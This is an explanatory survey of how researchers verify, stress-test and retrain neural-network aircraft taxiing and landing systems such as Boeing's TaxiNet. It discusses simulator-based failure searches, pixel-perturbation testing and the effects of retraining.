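# Formal verification and repair of neural-network aircraft taxiing and landing systems

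## How a camera-guided aircraft works and what has to be shown about it

Some experimental aircraft use a camera and a neural network to follow a runway or descend toward one. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from numerical weights fitted to examples, in this case images, rather than from rules written by an engineer. The network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and ordinary control software uses that estimate to steer. Since 2020, groups at universities, NASA, Boeing and other aerospace companies have tried to prove such systems safe, make them fail, and repair them. Most of this work concerns taxiing, the movement of an aircraft on the ground, and the most studied taxiing system is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network. Fewer studies cover landing.

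Ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities, according to Boeing (2025). That year the company tested automatic taxiing on a single-engine Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, and the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. Boeing's announcement mentions sensors and "advanced systems" but doesn't name a neural network, so we can't draw conclusions about TaxiNet from the trials.

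### The taxiing loop

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) studies a system with a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline in meters, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline in degrees. A short handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from a new place. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) splits this cycle into four steps: sense, perceive, choose and execute. Engineers call the cycle a closed loop because each steering decision affects the image used for the next one.

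Nearly all the proofs about taxiing use the same small model of that loop. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, write p for the cross-track error and θ for the heading error, and update them at each time step Δt as follows:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxi speed, 5 m/s, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 m. The steering angle φ comes from a proportional control law, meaning one that corrects each error in proportion to its size:

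φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The law takes p in meters and both angles in degrees. The model has no wind, no tire slip and no change of speed.

Suppose an aircraft is 2 m off the centerline and pointing 5° away from it, and Δt is one second. The controller computes φ = −0.74 × 2 − 0.44 × 5 = −3.68°. The aircraft travels along its old heading during that second, so p grows by 5 × sin 5°, or 0.44 m, to about 2.44 m. The heading error falls by tan 3.68°, which is 0.064 radians or about 3.7°, to about 1.3°. After one more step, the aircraft is 2.55 m from the line and points about 1° back toward it, so the distance then starts to shrink.

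The size of the time step changes these figures a little. In the version in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the motion advances in steps of 0.05 s, while the controller updates the steering once a second and holds it in between. The same start then leads to about 2.28 m after one second instead of 2.44 m, because the aircraft begins to turn immediately.

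### What a wrong estimate does

The controller receives only the network's estimates of p and θ, and the effect of a wrong estimate depends mostly on how long it lasts. Suppose that for a single image the network estimates the heading correctly but places the aircraft in the example at −3 m, on the wrong side of the line. The two terms of the control law then almost cancel (φ = 2.22 − 2.2 = 0.02°), and the aircraft keeps its outward heading for another second. If the next estimate is correct, the aircraft ends up about 0.3 m further out after two seconds than it otherwise would have, which is harmless on a wide runway.

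A constant offset, by contrast, keeps the aircraft off the centerline. If every estimate of p is 2 m too low, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft settles 2 m from the centerline. With a constant error in the heading estimate, the aircraft settles where 0.74p balances 0.44 times the error, so a 5° error keeps it about 3 m from the centerline. The worst of the simple cases is an estimate that stops changing. If the cross-track estimate is stuck at −3 m, the aircraft in the example holds its 5° heading and crosses a runway edge 10 m from the centerline after about 18 seconds.

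So a network's average accuracy is a poor guide to the safety of the loop. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports mean absolute errors of 1.185 m in position and 7.86° in heading for one version of TaxiNet on 11,108 images. If the errors change direction from one image to the next, much of their effect cancels out in the loop. But under the control law above, a heading error of 7.86° that always pointed the same way would hold the aircraft 4.7 m from the line.

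### Several networks with one name

Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a program run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The program studied how to give assurance about machines with learned components. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), teams from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. connected their tools to a Boeing simulator rig and a small test aircraft, and centerline tracking was one of the assigned problems. Collins Aerospace, which worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, calls the Boeing platform Deep Taxi.

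The research papers do not all describe the same network. *Case Study*, by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, describes a 24-layer network from Boeing. Five of the layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture. The network reads color images of 360×200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image. Păsăreanu and colleagues give a matching description of theirs. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) reports the same image size but on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable weights, followed by a more elaborate controller. Fremont and colleagues began with a network from Boeing, which did not tell them which images it had used in training. They later trained their own copy using Boeing's procedure, and all their published figures come from networks trained at Berkeley.

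The small taxi network is a separate system. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built it at Stanford so that a proof tool could handle it, and described it in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. They crop the sky and the aircraft's nose out of the camera image, convert the rest to a 128×256 grayscale picture, and divide it into 128 square blocks. They replace each block with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which preserves the painted markings and produces an 8×16 image. They then shift all the values so that their average is 0.5, which makes the network less sensitive to overall brightness.

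The network that reads it has 32 ReLUs, units that pass a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. It works well in ordinary conditions. In 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud, starting up to 5 m from the centerline, the aircraft was on average 0.287 m from it after 20 seconds and at most 1.015 m.

Most closed-loop proofs about taxiing concern this small network. Combined with a learned model of its camera, it is still used as a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Other groups have rebuilt the task from scratch. For instance, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses MobileNetV2, a standard image-recognition network, on 240×320 images. None of these networks shares its weights with Boeing's 24-layer network, and a proof about one of them does not carry over to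 another.

Most of them do get their images from the same source, the commercial flight simulator X-Plane. X-Plane draws the view from the wing and computes how the aircraft moves, and a free NASA add-on lets an outside program set the aircraft's position, the weather and the time of day. Julian and colleagues, and later Katz and colleagues, used it to simulate a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan on runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. A simulator allows thousands of runs without risk to anyone, but its quirks affect the evidence. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so a test at 10% rain would in effect have been a dry one.

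### What counts as safe

Fremont and colleagues report that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. Many of their test runs began up to 8 m away, where that requirement fails immediately, so for those runs they required only that the aircraft come within 1.5 m of the centerline within 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

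Other groups chose much looser limits. Păsăreanu and colleagues, also following Boeing's indications, count it as a failure when the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centerline or turned more than 35° from it, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) keeps the same limits. Katz and colleagues set their runway edges 10 m to either side of the centerline. In *SAVER* (2024), which uses the same control law, the aircraft starts 5 m off the centerline and must be within 1 m of it after 100 m of taxiing.

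| Source | Requirement | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Within 1.5 m always, or from 10 seconds onward | Aircraft simulated in X-Plane |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | At most 8 m; at most 35° | Simplified model with a few position and heading bands |
| Katz and colleagues | At most 10 m; ends near the centerline | The motion equations above, with a learned camera |
| Julian and colleagues | At most 10 m | Aircraft simulated in X-Plane, with altered images |
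| *SAVER* | Within 1 m after 100 m of taxiing | Taxiing aircraft, with random noise on the images |
| Kadron and colleagues | Estimates within 1 m and 5° of the truth; estimates at most 10 m and 90° | The network's output only |

An aircraft that stays 3 m from the centerline violates Boeing's 1.5 m rule but satisfies the 8 m and 10 m rules, so a success rate under one requirement cannot be directly compared with a probability or a proof under another. Starting positions, run lengths and speeds also differ. The proofs fix the speed at 5 m/s, about 10 knots, while the worked example in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) has an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. At 25 knots, the same heading error carries the aircraft sideways two and a half times as fast.

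That work also distinguishes two aims that are easily confused when a system is called "safe". The functional aim is to keep both errors within set bounds, and the safety aim is to stay on the runway. Boeing's 1.5 m figure applies to the functional aim and the 8 m and 10 m figures to the safety aim, so a system could often fail the first and still seldom run off the side of the runway.

The limits of 10 m and 90° in Kadron and colleagues' study apply to the network's estimate, not to the aircraft itself. Because Boeing had written the 24-layer network so that its outputs could never exceed those values, it would meet the requirement even if the aircraft were in the grass.

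### How landing differs

Two numbers describe the taxiing aircraft. For an approaching aircraft, *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) describes the camera's pose with six, three for position and three for roll, pitch and yaw. In a typical pipeline, described in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a network first finds the runway in the image and crops to it. Another step then locates features such as the runway's four corners. Finally, a pose calculation works out where the aircraft must be for the corners to appear where they do. If the first step crops the image badly, the error carries through to the later steps.

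The calculation uses the geometry of a pinhole camera, in which an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. If a runway is 45 m wide and the camera's focal length equals 1,000 pixels, the near end of the runway is 15 pixels wide in the image from 3 km away, and a one-pixel error shifts the estimated distance by about 200 m. From 300 m away, it is 150 pixels wide, and the same error shifts the estimate by only 2 m.

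Runways have known dimensions and high-contrast markings, so landing research, unlike most taxiing research, can use a formula that links the aircraft's position to at least part of the image. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) bases its proofs on such a formula. The data are less satisfactory. *LARD 2.0* (2026) observes that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary images or a single simulator and rarely describe in detail their operational design domain, meaning the airports, light, weather and distances in which the system is meant to work.

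### Searching, proving and repairing

Falsification is an automated search for conditions under which a system violates its requirement. A program picks a starting position, a time of day and some weather, runs the simulator and checks the result. It then repeats the process, often using earlier results to choose the next conditions. Each failure it finds is a counterexample, a specific situation that engineers can replay and study. If the search finds no failures, that doesn't prove the system meets its requirement, because the next run might have failed.

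Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every case in a stated set. For a network alone, the usual question is whether any input in a set X can produce an output in a forbidden set Y. A verification tool either proves that no input in X can, finds one that does, or runs out of time. A proof applies only to inputs in X.

Researchers who verify image networks most often prove local robustness. Julian and colleagues define a network f as locally robust at an image x if its output changes by less than ε whenever every pixel changes by less than δ. The original output need not be correct, so a network that places the aircraft 5 m from its true position can still be robust. The property also concerns one image at a time, whereas the harm in the examples above came from errors that persisted over many images.

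To prove something about the whole loop, researchers compute reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the aircraft could be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. Exact sets are usually infeasible to compute, so the tools compute an overapproximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. Katz and colleagues do this by taking the extremes of each equation separately. If p lies between 1.5 and 2.5 m, θ between 4° and 6°, and the steering angle between −5° and −2°, this method gives p between 1.85 and 3.02 m and θ between about −1° and 4° one second later.

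The resulting box includes 1.85 m with 4°, which cannot occur because a distance of 1.85 m requires an initial heading of 4°, while a final heading of 4° requires an initial heading of 6°. If the whole box is on the runway, the aircraft certainly is too. If a corner extends past the edge, the aircraft may really be able to leave the runway, or the overlap may come from the rounding up, which adds excess at every step. Some analyses therefore also run backward, starting from the states off the runway and collecting every state that might lead there.

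Repair means changing the network after engineers find failures. They can retrain it on new images or edit its weights directly so that a stated property holds. Either way, they have to check the repaired network from the beginning, because fixing one failure can cause another.

### The set of all images that look like a runway

A proof must start from a defined set of inputs. For a controller that reads p and θ directly, this set is easy to define, for example as p between −10 and 10 m and θ between −10° and 10°. Katz and colleagues point out that the corresponding set for a camera would be all images that look like a runway, which nobody can write down. No formula on pixel values separates a picture of wet tarmac at dusk from a meaningless gray pattern. A proof that allowed every combination of pixels would fail, because some combinations would make any network steer the aircraft off the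 pavement.

The size of the image makes verification harder still. Katz and colleagues split the two-number state into 128 slices along each dimension, which gives 16,384 cells to check. Even for the small network, which takes an 8×16 image, splitting each pixel's range into only two slices, dark and bright, would give 2 to the power of 128 cells, a number with 39 digits.

Păsăreanu and colleagues stress that the same aircraft position can produce many different images, depending on light, weather and temporary camera faults. Even under constant light, the dashes of the centerline shift in the image as the aircraft rolls forward, although p and θ stay the same. Conversely, some images have no corresponding position. Kadron and colleagues wanted to prove that the estimate is close to the truth for every image in a region around their recorded ones, but most images in such a region are not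 photographs of anything, so there is no true position to compare the estimate with.

Every method in this field replaces "all runway images" with something narrower: the images a simulator generates, small changes to recorded images, the output of a learned or geometric camera model, or a table of measured errors. The value of a result depends on how well the substitute covers what a real camera would produce, and this is seldom proved. Akinwande and colleagues, whose learned camera model reproduces unseen simulator images more faithfully than earlier ones did, state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces.

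## Failures found by searching a flight simulator

The most direct way to examine a taxiing system is to run it in a simulator under many conditions and see where the aircraft goes. Fremont and colleagues did this with Boeing's TaxiNet. They used VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced in *VERIFAI* (2019) as a toolkit for testing systems with learned components. VerifAI runs the search in the X-Plane flight simulator, scores each simulation against the requirement and stores the result in a table.

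### Describing the conditions

The conditions come from a program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes with some details chosen at random. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains the need for such a language with an example from road traffic. If a program placed 12 cars at random, many would face sideways or backward, and some would overlap. By default, Scenic places each car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The line `Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))` places another car 20 to 40 m ahead of the camera and up to 10 m to either side. Every run gives a different scene, so a Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes.

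The program for TaxiNet sets six quantities:

| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centerline | Up to 8 m on either side |
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting heading error | Up to 30° either way |
| Time of day | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

Only some of X-Plane's cloud types can occur with rain, so rain and clouds depend on each other. At first, the team also varied the position and appearance of a tire mark painted on the runway, but they dropped it after finding that it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet.

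These ranges are deliberately wide. An aircraft that starts 8 m from the centerline and points 30° away from it is already in some trouble, but the team chose the limits so that the aircraft could always get back in time to meet the requirement.

Boeing had not told the Berkeley team which images it used to train the network, so the team couldn't aim its tests at gaps in the training set. The team later repeated all the experiments on its own copy of the network and got qualitatively the same results.

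### Scoring a run

VerifAI needs the requirement in a form that a computer can check. Fremont and colleagues wrote it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how something changes over time:

◇<sub>[0,10]</sub> □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

CTE is the size of the cross-track error in meters. The square means "always, from this moment on", and the diamond means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". The formula expresses the version of Boeing's 1.5 m rule that gives the aircraft 10 seconds to reach the centerline.

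VerifAI also computes a number called robustness, written ρ, because a pass or fail alone would give the search very little information. ρ is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. For the stricter rule that the aircraft must always be within 1.5 m of the centerline, ρ is 1.5 minus the largest distance during the run. A largest distance of 0.9 m gives a score of 0.6, and one of 4 m gives −2.5. With the 10-second allowance, only the distances after the tenth second count, so an aircraft that starts 8 m away but stays within half a meter after the tenth second scores at least 1.

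Such a score lets a search distinguish a near miss from a comfortable success and try more conditions like the near miss. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe robustness as a natural choice for guiding such searches, but with drawbacks. It can change abruptly, which makes it hard to optimize. When a requirement combines several quantities, the one with the largest numbers can also dominate the score. A rule about both meters and degrees would have this problem, but Boeing's rule involves only meters.

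### What 4,000 runs showed

In the first experiment, the team found failures without a guided search, by drawing just over 4,000 sets of conditions at random from the Scenic program. TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of the runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely.

The team drew the runs independently, so the first figure is accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points and the second to within about 0.9. But both depend on the Scenic program, which makes every starting angle up to 30° as likely as a straight start. If the program had placed every aircraft near the centerline at noon, the failure rate would have been much lower. So the 9.1% is not the chance that TaxiNet would leave a real runway on an ordinary day. The table of runs is more useful because it shows which conditions the failures have in common.

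### Tracing the failures to their causes

The team plotted the scores against each of the six quantities. The time of day had a strong effect. Almost every run met the requirement in the late morning, but TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the centerline in the early morning. The team attributed these failures to dim light.

The second pattern was that TaxiNet performed about equally well along most of the runway, but the aircraft veered off completely between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. Scores there were around −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 m from the centerline. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images both the centerline and the edge markings are obscured at the crossing.

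A guided search later found the same place without using a map. The team ran VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, which gradually shifts probability toward conditions that produce bad scores, on a retrained version of the network. The original program starts 10% of runs between 1,400 and 1,600 m, but after about 1,200 runs the sampler had raised that share to about 79%.

The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m. TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did much worse under a clear sky. Bright light could not explain the poor afternoon results, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. The team compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds.

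To test this explanation, they wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, in which only the time of day changed, and ran it with and without X-Plane's shadows. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon when shadows were on, but the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. This is better evidence than the team had for the effect of dim light, because the two sets of runs differed only in the shadow. Being able to run this kind of test is one of the advantages of a simulator, since a researcher can't switch off a real aircraft's shadow on a sunny day.

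Failures also occurred at good times of day and on easy stretches of runway. Some of these came from starting at an extreme angle or far from the centerline.

To find out which part of the system was at fault, the team removed the network, gave TaxiNet's controller the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator, and repeated the runs that had failed. All of them now met the requirement, so the failures came from the network's wrong estimates. A more cautious controller, such as one that averaged several estimates, might still have coped with some of those errors. The team went on to retrain the network, which raised the success rate to between 82% and 86%.

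### Another network, other failures

The shadow problem is specific to the TaxiNet version that Fremont and colleagues tested, and other taxiing networks fail for other reasons. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) examined a network that follows the design of Katz and colleagues. They divided part of the runway into a grid of about a million positions and headings, used X-Plane to render one image for each grid point, and recorded how the network would steer there. They then calculated backward from these steering commands to find which starting points lead off the runway. This took about 6.5 hours, compared with their estimate of 67.5 days for simulating a full run from every point. The result is approximate because the calculation uses the network's behavior only at the grid points.

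One group of failures occurred in the morning when the aircraft started to the right of the centerline at a certain place along the runway. The network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline and steered toward it until the aircraft left the pavement. Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a patch of runway color, and the aircraft then taxied normally. It also taxied normally from the same spot at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Elsewhere on the runway, the system performed worse at night because the network could not make out the centerline.

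These starting points are so sparse that the team needed 145 random runs on average to find this failure once. A tester who stopped after 100 random runs would miss it about half the time.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, later extended the analysis to three times of day and two kinds of sky. The aircraft's shadow was visible in the evening images, but neither it nor clouds made a significant difference. According to the paper, clouds had little effect because the system averages blocks of pixels before the network reads the image, which removes most of the difference between a clear and an overcast scene. Nobody has tested whether the averaging also explains why the shadow did so little harm here. An engineer can't assume that the known failures of one taxiing network apply to the next.

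### Searching for small changes to the image

Julian and colleagues searched for failures by changing the pixels of the small taxi network's input rather than the weather or the light. The network had done well in their 400 ordinary simulated runs, with a heading error below 2° after 20 seconds in every one. But all of those runs were set between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., so they didn't cover the early morning, when Boeing's network did worst.

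The method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Images are difficult to search because they can be disturbed in so many ways. Even the small network reads 128 pixels, and the search has to choose a new disturbance for every image, once per second. Julian and colleagues reduced each choice to a single number, δ. Its size is the most that any pixel may change, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and its sign determines whether to push the steering command up or down. Marabou, a tool that proves or refutes statements about neural networks, then finds the pixel changes within that limit that push the command furthest in the chosen direction.

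Marabou returns only yes or no to a query, such as whether any allowed pattern can change the command by at least a given amount. The team therefore ran ten queries at a time, each with a different amount, and narrowed the range until they knew the largest possible change to within a small tolerance.

They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs, to make the remaining sequence of choices about direction and strength. It builds a tree of possible sequences, tries them in the simulator, and returns more often to promising branches while still exploring new ones. A run fails if the aircraft is more than 10 m from the centerline, and each run covers at most 200 m of runway. A sequence that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance from failure. Among sequences that do fail, the search ranks those with more probable disturbances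 higher.

| Largest pixel change (δ) | Choices at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 2 | No failure found |
| 0.027 | 2 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | 2 | Failure after 26 steps |
| 0.035 | 2 | Failure after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | 2 | Failure after 11 steps |
| 0.035 | 6 | Failure after 46 steps |

With two choices, every disturbance has full strength and only its direction varies. The critical value of 0.028 is small, about 7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

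How the aircraft leaves the pavement depends on the strength of the disturbance. At 0.040, pushing the steering command the same way every time is enough to send the aircraft off to the left. At 0.035, the controller corrects the resulting error before the aircraft reaches the edge, so the search instead turned the aircraft to the right and then sharply to the left, across the centerline and off the other side. When the search could choose among six disturbances, including weaker ones, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centerline until one swing carried it over the edge. I doubt that many engineers would have thought of this sequence when writing tests by hand.

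In the images, the disturbances darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway until they were hard to see, which suggests that the network relies on those lines. The disturbances had by far their greatest effect when the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two painted dashes. To check this, the team replayed the same strategy from different points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed in a gap and stayed on the taxiway otherwise.

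Random disturbances did not reveal these failures. The team replaced Marabou with a simple procedure that tried 5,000 random patterns for each image and used the most effective one. This took about as long as running Marabou, but at δ = 0.035 the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centerline.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose all 128 pixels affect the steering command equally and their effects add up. The worst pattern changes every pixel by the full δ in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 128δ. In a random pattern, most of the changes cancel out, and the best of 5,000 such patterns reaches only about 24δ, less than a fifth of the worst case. Random changes also mostly cancel out in the real network, although it is more complicated, and the gap between the best random pattern and the worst case widens as images get larger.

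The "most likely failure" is the most likely one under Julian and colleagues' assumption that the size of a disturbance follows a bell curve around zero, so that small disturbances are more probable than large ones. By this measure, the failure at 0.040 was more likely than the one at 0.028, because it needed only 11 disturbances instead of 26. The assumed probability depends only on a disturbance's size, but Marabou picks the most harmful pattern of that size, and a dirty lens or a noisy sensor would have to produce nearly that pattern many times in a row. We can therefore use these probabilities to rank the failures that the search found, but not to estimate how often such failures would happen.

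### A landing system

Landing has received less of this kind of testing. A group at the University of Michigan, with support from Collins Aerospace, built a camera-based landing system to search it for failures. They presented the work at the AIAA SciTech forum in 2021. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) simulated a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engine airplane, on its approach to runway 06 at Ann Arbor. The system controls the airplane over the last 800 m before the runway.

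The system follows the usual landing pipeline, but uses a neural network only for the first step, finding the runway in the image. The team had adapted this network with 450 X-Plane pictures. Conventional image-matching software then locates the runway's corners by comparing the image with stored references.

The requirement for the approach has five parts, which must all hold until the aircraft is about 5 m above the ground:

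- The forward speed must be near 1.3 times the stall speed, at most 5 knots below it or 10 knots above.
- The sideways speed must be at most 3 knots.
- The aircraft must not climb, and must not descend at more than twice the normal rate.
- Its sideways position must be within a 2° angle of the runway's extended centerline.
- Its height must be within about 0.7° of the standard 3° descent path.

The team compared these limits with recordings of two real flights, an airliner arriving in New York and a Cessna over Ann Arbor. Both flights broke the limit on forward speed, and the airliner also broke the limit on height at the very end. The team suspected measurement noise, and pointed out that the limits are rough estimates that pilots don't have to follow exactly. A violation in this study therefore means that the approach strayed outside these limits, which is much less serious than a crash.

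In the first experiment, which left out the camera, the controller received the true state of the aircraft, and Breach, a falsification tool, added noise to one quantity at a time. The team increased the noise until Breach found a violation. The controller tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in sideways position, 2.5° in yaw and 16% in height. The vision system's errors were much smaller, averaging 0.28 m sideways, 0.04° in yaw and 0.69 m in height. When the team put the camera back and started the aircraft on the correct descent path, the aircraft broke none of the five rules.

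These tolerances are encouraging but less certain than they look, because Breach had only five attempts at each noise level. If one in five noise sequences at some level caused a violation, five random attempts would miss it about a third of the time. Breach's search is more effective than random sampling, but five attempts is still very few. Breach also disturbed only one quantity at a time, whereas a badly located runway corner would affect several at once.

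The second experiment did produce failures. The team started the aircraft off the correct path, at 441 combinations of sideways and vertical offsets of up to 10 m. When the controller received true positions, it met the requirement for sideways offsets between −6 and 7 m and vertical offsets between −9 and 8 m. When it relied on camera-based estimates instead, the acceptable ranges shrank to between −4 and 6 m sideways and between −7 and 6 m vertically. If we treat both regions as rectangles, using the camera reduced the area of acceptable starting positions by about 40%. The boundary between success and failure also became less clear, because the vision system's errors were hard to predict.

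Most violations were mild. Large sideways offsets led to too much sideways speed, and large vertical offsets broke the rule on descent rate. But in some runs the vision system stopped giving reasonable estimates and the landing failed. This usually happened when the aircraft swung so severely that the runway disappeared from the picture, which left the system with nothing to measure when a good estimate mattered most.

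The search was narrower than the one for TaxiNet. The team simulated no wind and varied the noise and starting position, while Fremont and colleagues also varied the weather and time of day. The pictures used to adapt the network came from the same simulator as the tests. We therefore know something about how this system handles a poor start to an approach at Ann Arbor, but very little about how it would handle a low sun or an unfamiliar airport.

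### Realistic scenes and altered pixels as evidence

Fremont and colleagues stress that their failures could easily arise in the real world, unlike failures caused by tiny changes to individual pixels. I think they are mostly right, since every airport has early mornings and many have crossing runways. An engineer can replay such a failure, see what is wrong in the picture, and decide either to improve the network or to forbid its use in those conditions. It is much harder to know what to do about a sequence of 26 pixel patterns that a camera might never produce.

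Pixel searches are still useful because a search over scenes can only vary what someone has written into the program, which for TaxiNet was six quantities on one runway. The search by Julian and colleagues made no assumptions about what might go wrong in the picture, and it pointed to faint edge lines and gaps between dashes. Both have physical counterparts, such as worn paint. The next step is to test those counterparts directly, and Julian and colleagues suggest skid marks and reflective puddles. The one related result is the tire mark that Fremont and colleagues dropped, which was harmless. It is weak evidence, because they used a different network and didn't aim the mark at a known weakness.

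Both kinds of failure also depend on the simulator. X-Plane's shadows and runway markings may look different enough from real ones that some failures would not occur in the real world, while others would occur only there. Tests on small drones give some evidence of how well simulated failures carry over. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reproduced four of six simulated faults in field tests. The other two, which concerned the drone's geofence and failsafe behavior, came out differently in the field. All six faults were in flight software and had little to do with images, so the share that carries over could well be lower for camera systems.

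### When a search finds nothing

Corso and colleagues point out that showing a system has no failures by testing it from the outside might take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples, although confidence grows with more sampling. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) likewise object that the landing study's method can't guarantee that it finds every counterexample.

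Random tests do let us put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 400 independent runs all succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.75%, but only under the conditions from which the runs were drawn. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure. At 20 seconds each, that is almost two years of simulated taxiing, and a new runway or camera might mean starting again.

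Guided searches are better at finding failures, but they don't allow this calculation, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods also tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave others unexplored. The tree search that found no failure at δ = 0.027 tried only some of the possible sequences from one starting point near the centerline, so a different start or a longer search might have found one.

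## Retraining the network on the failures, and how much it helped

Because the failures that Fremont and colleagues found in TaxiNet came from the network's estimates, a better network could remove them without any change to the controller. The team trained several new versions with the same number of images and the same training settings as the original, so any improvement had to come from the choice of images or from chance.

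### Three new training sets

For the first new version, the team ran the Scenic program that had generated the test conditions and captured one image from each set of conditions. They did not pick out conditions in which the original network had failed.

The second version used the same program but drew the values from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of evenly spread numbers, instead of at random. Random draws leave clumps and gaps. If a program draws 128 random times of day, and the day is divided into 128 equal slots, about 47 of the slots stay empty. A Halton sequence would put one time in every slot.

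For the third version, the team rewrote part of the program so that 50% of the images, up from 20%, came from between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway, around the crossing. Another 35%, also up from 20%, came from the first 400 m, where the Halton version had trouble. The total number of images stayed the same, and the share from the remaining 1,200 m of runway fell from 60% to 15%.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
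|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, random draws | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more from the crossing and the runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came with the first new image set, which gave no special weight to failures. The new images and the test runs came from the same program and runway, which probably explains much of the improvement. The 82% result applies to familiar conditions, and the network might do much worse at another airport.

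Halton sampling hardly changed the success rate. With about 4,000 runs per network, the difference between 82% and 83% is within sampling error. But the share of runs that left the runway fell from 3.9% (about 156 runs) to 0.6% (about 24). The paper doesn't explain this drop. Perhaps the worst failures came from combinations of conditions that the random set had missed.

### What retraining fixed

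Retraining on the first new set was enough to remove the lighting problems. The retrained network performed consistently all day under each type of cloud, including on the clear afternoons when the aircraft's shadow had caused errors in the original network.

The crossing was harder, and the Halton version still handled it badly. The third version rarely left the runway there, but it typically strayed several meters from the centerline, which breaks Boeing's 1.5 m rule. It also did worse than the other two new versions on the rest of the runway, where it had only a quarter as many training images as they did. The team suggested that further progress might need larger training sets.

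The researchers judged a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", although they noted that TaxiNet is a simple prototype not meant for deployment. They had searched, diagnosed and retrained only once, and planned to repeat the cycle and to try more images and a more complex network.

### How cross-entropy sampling learns where failures lie

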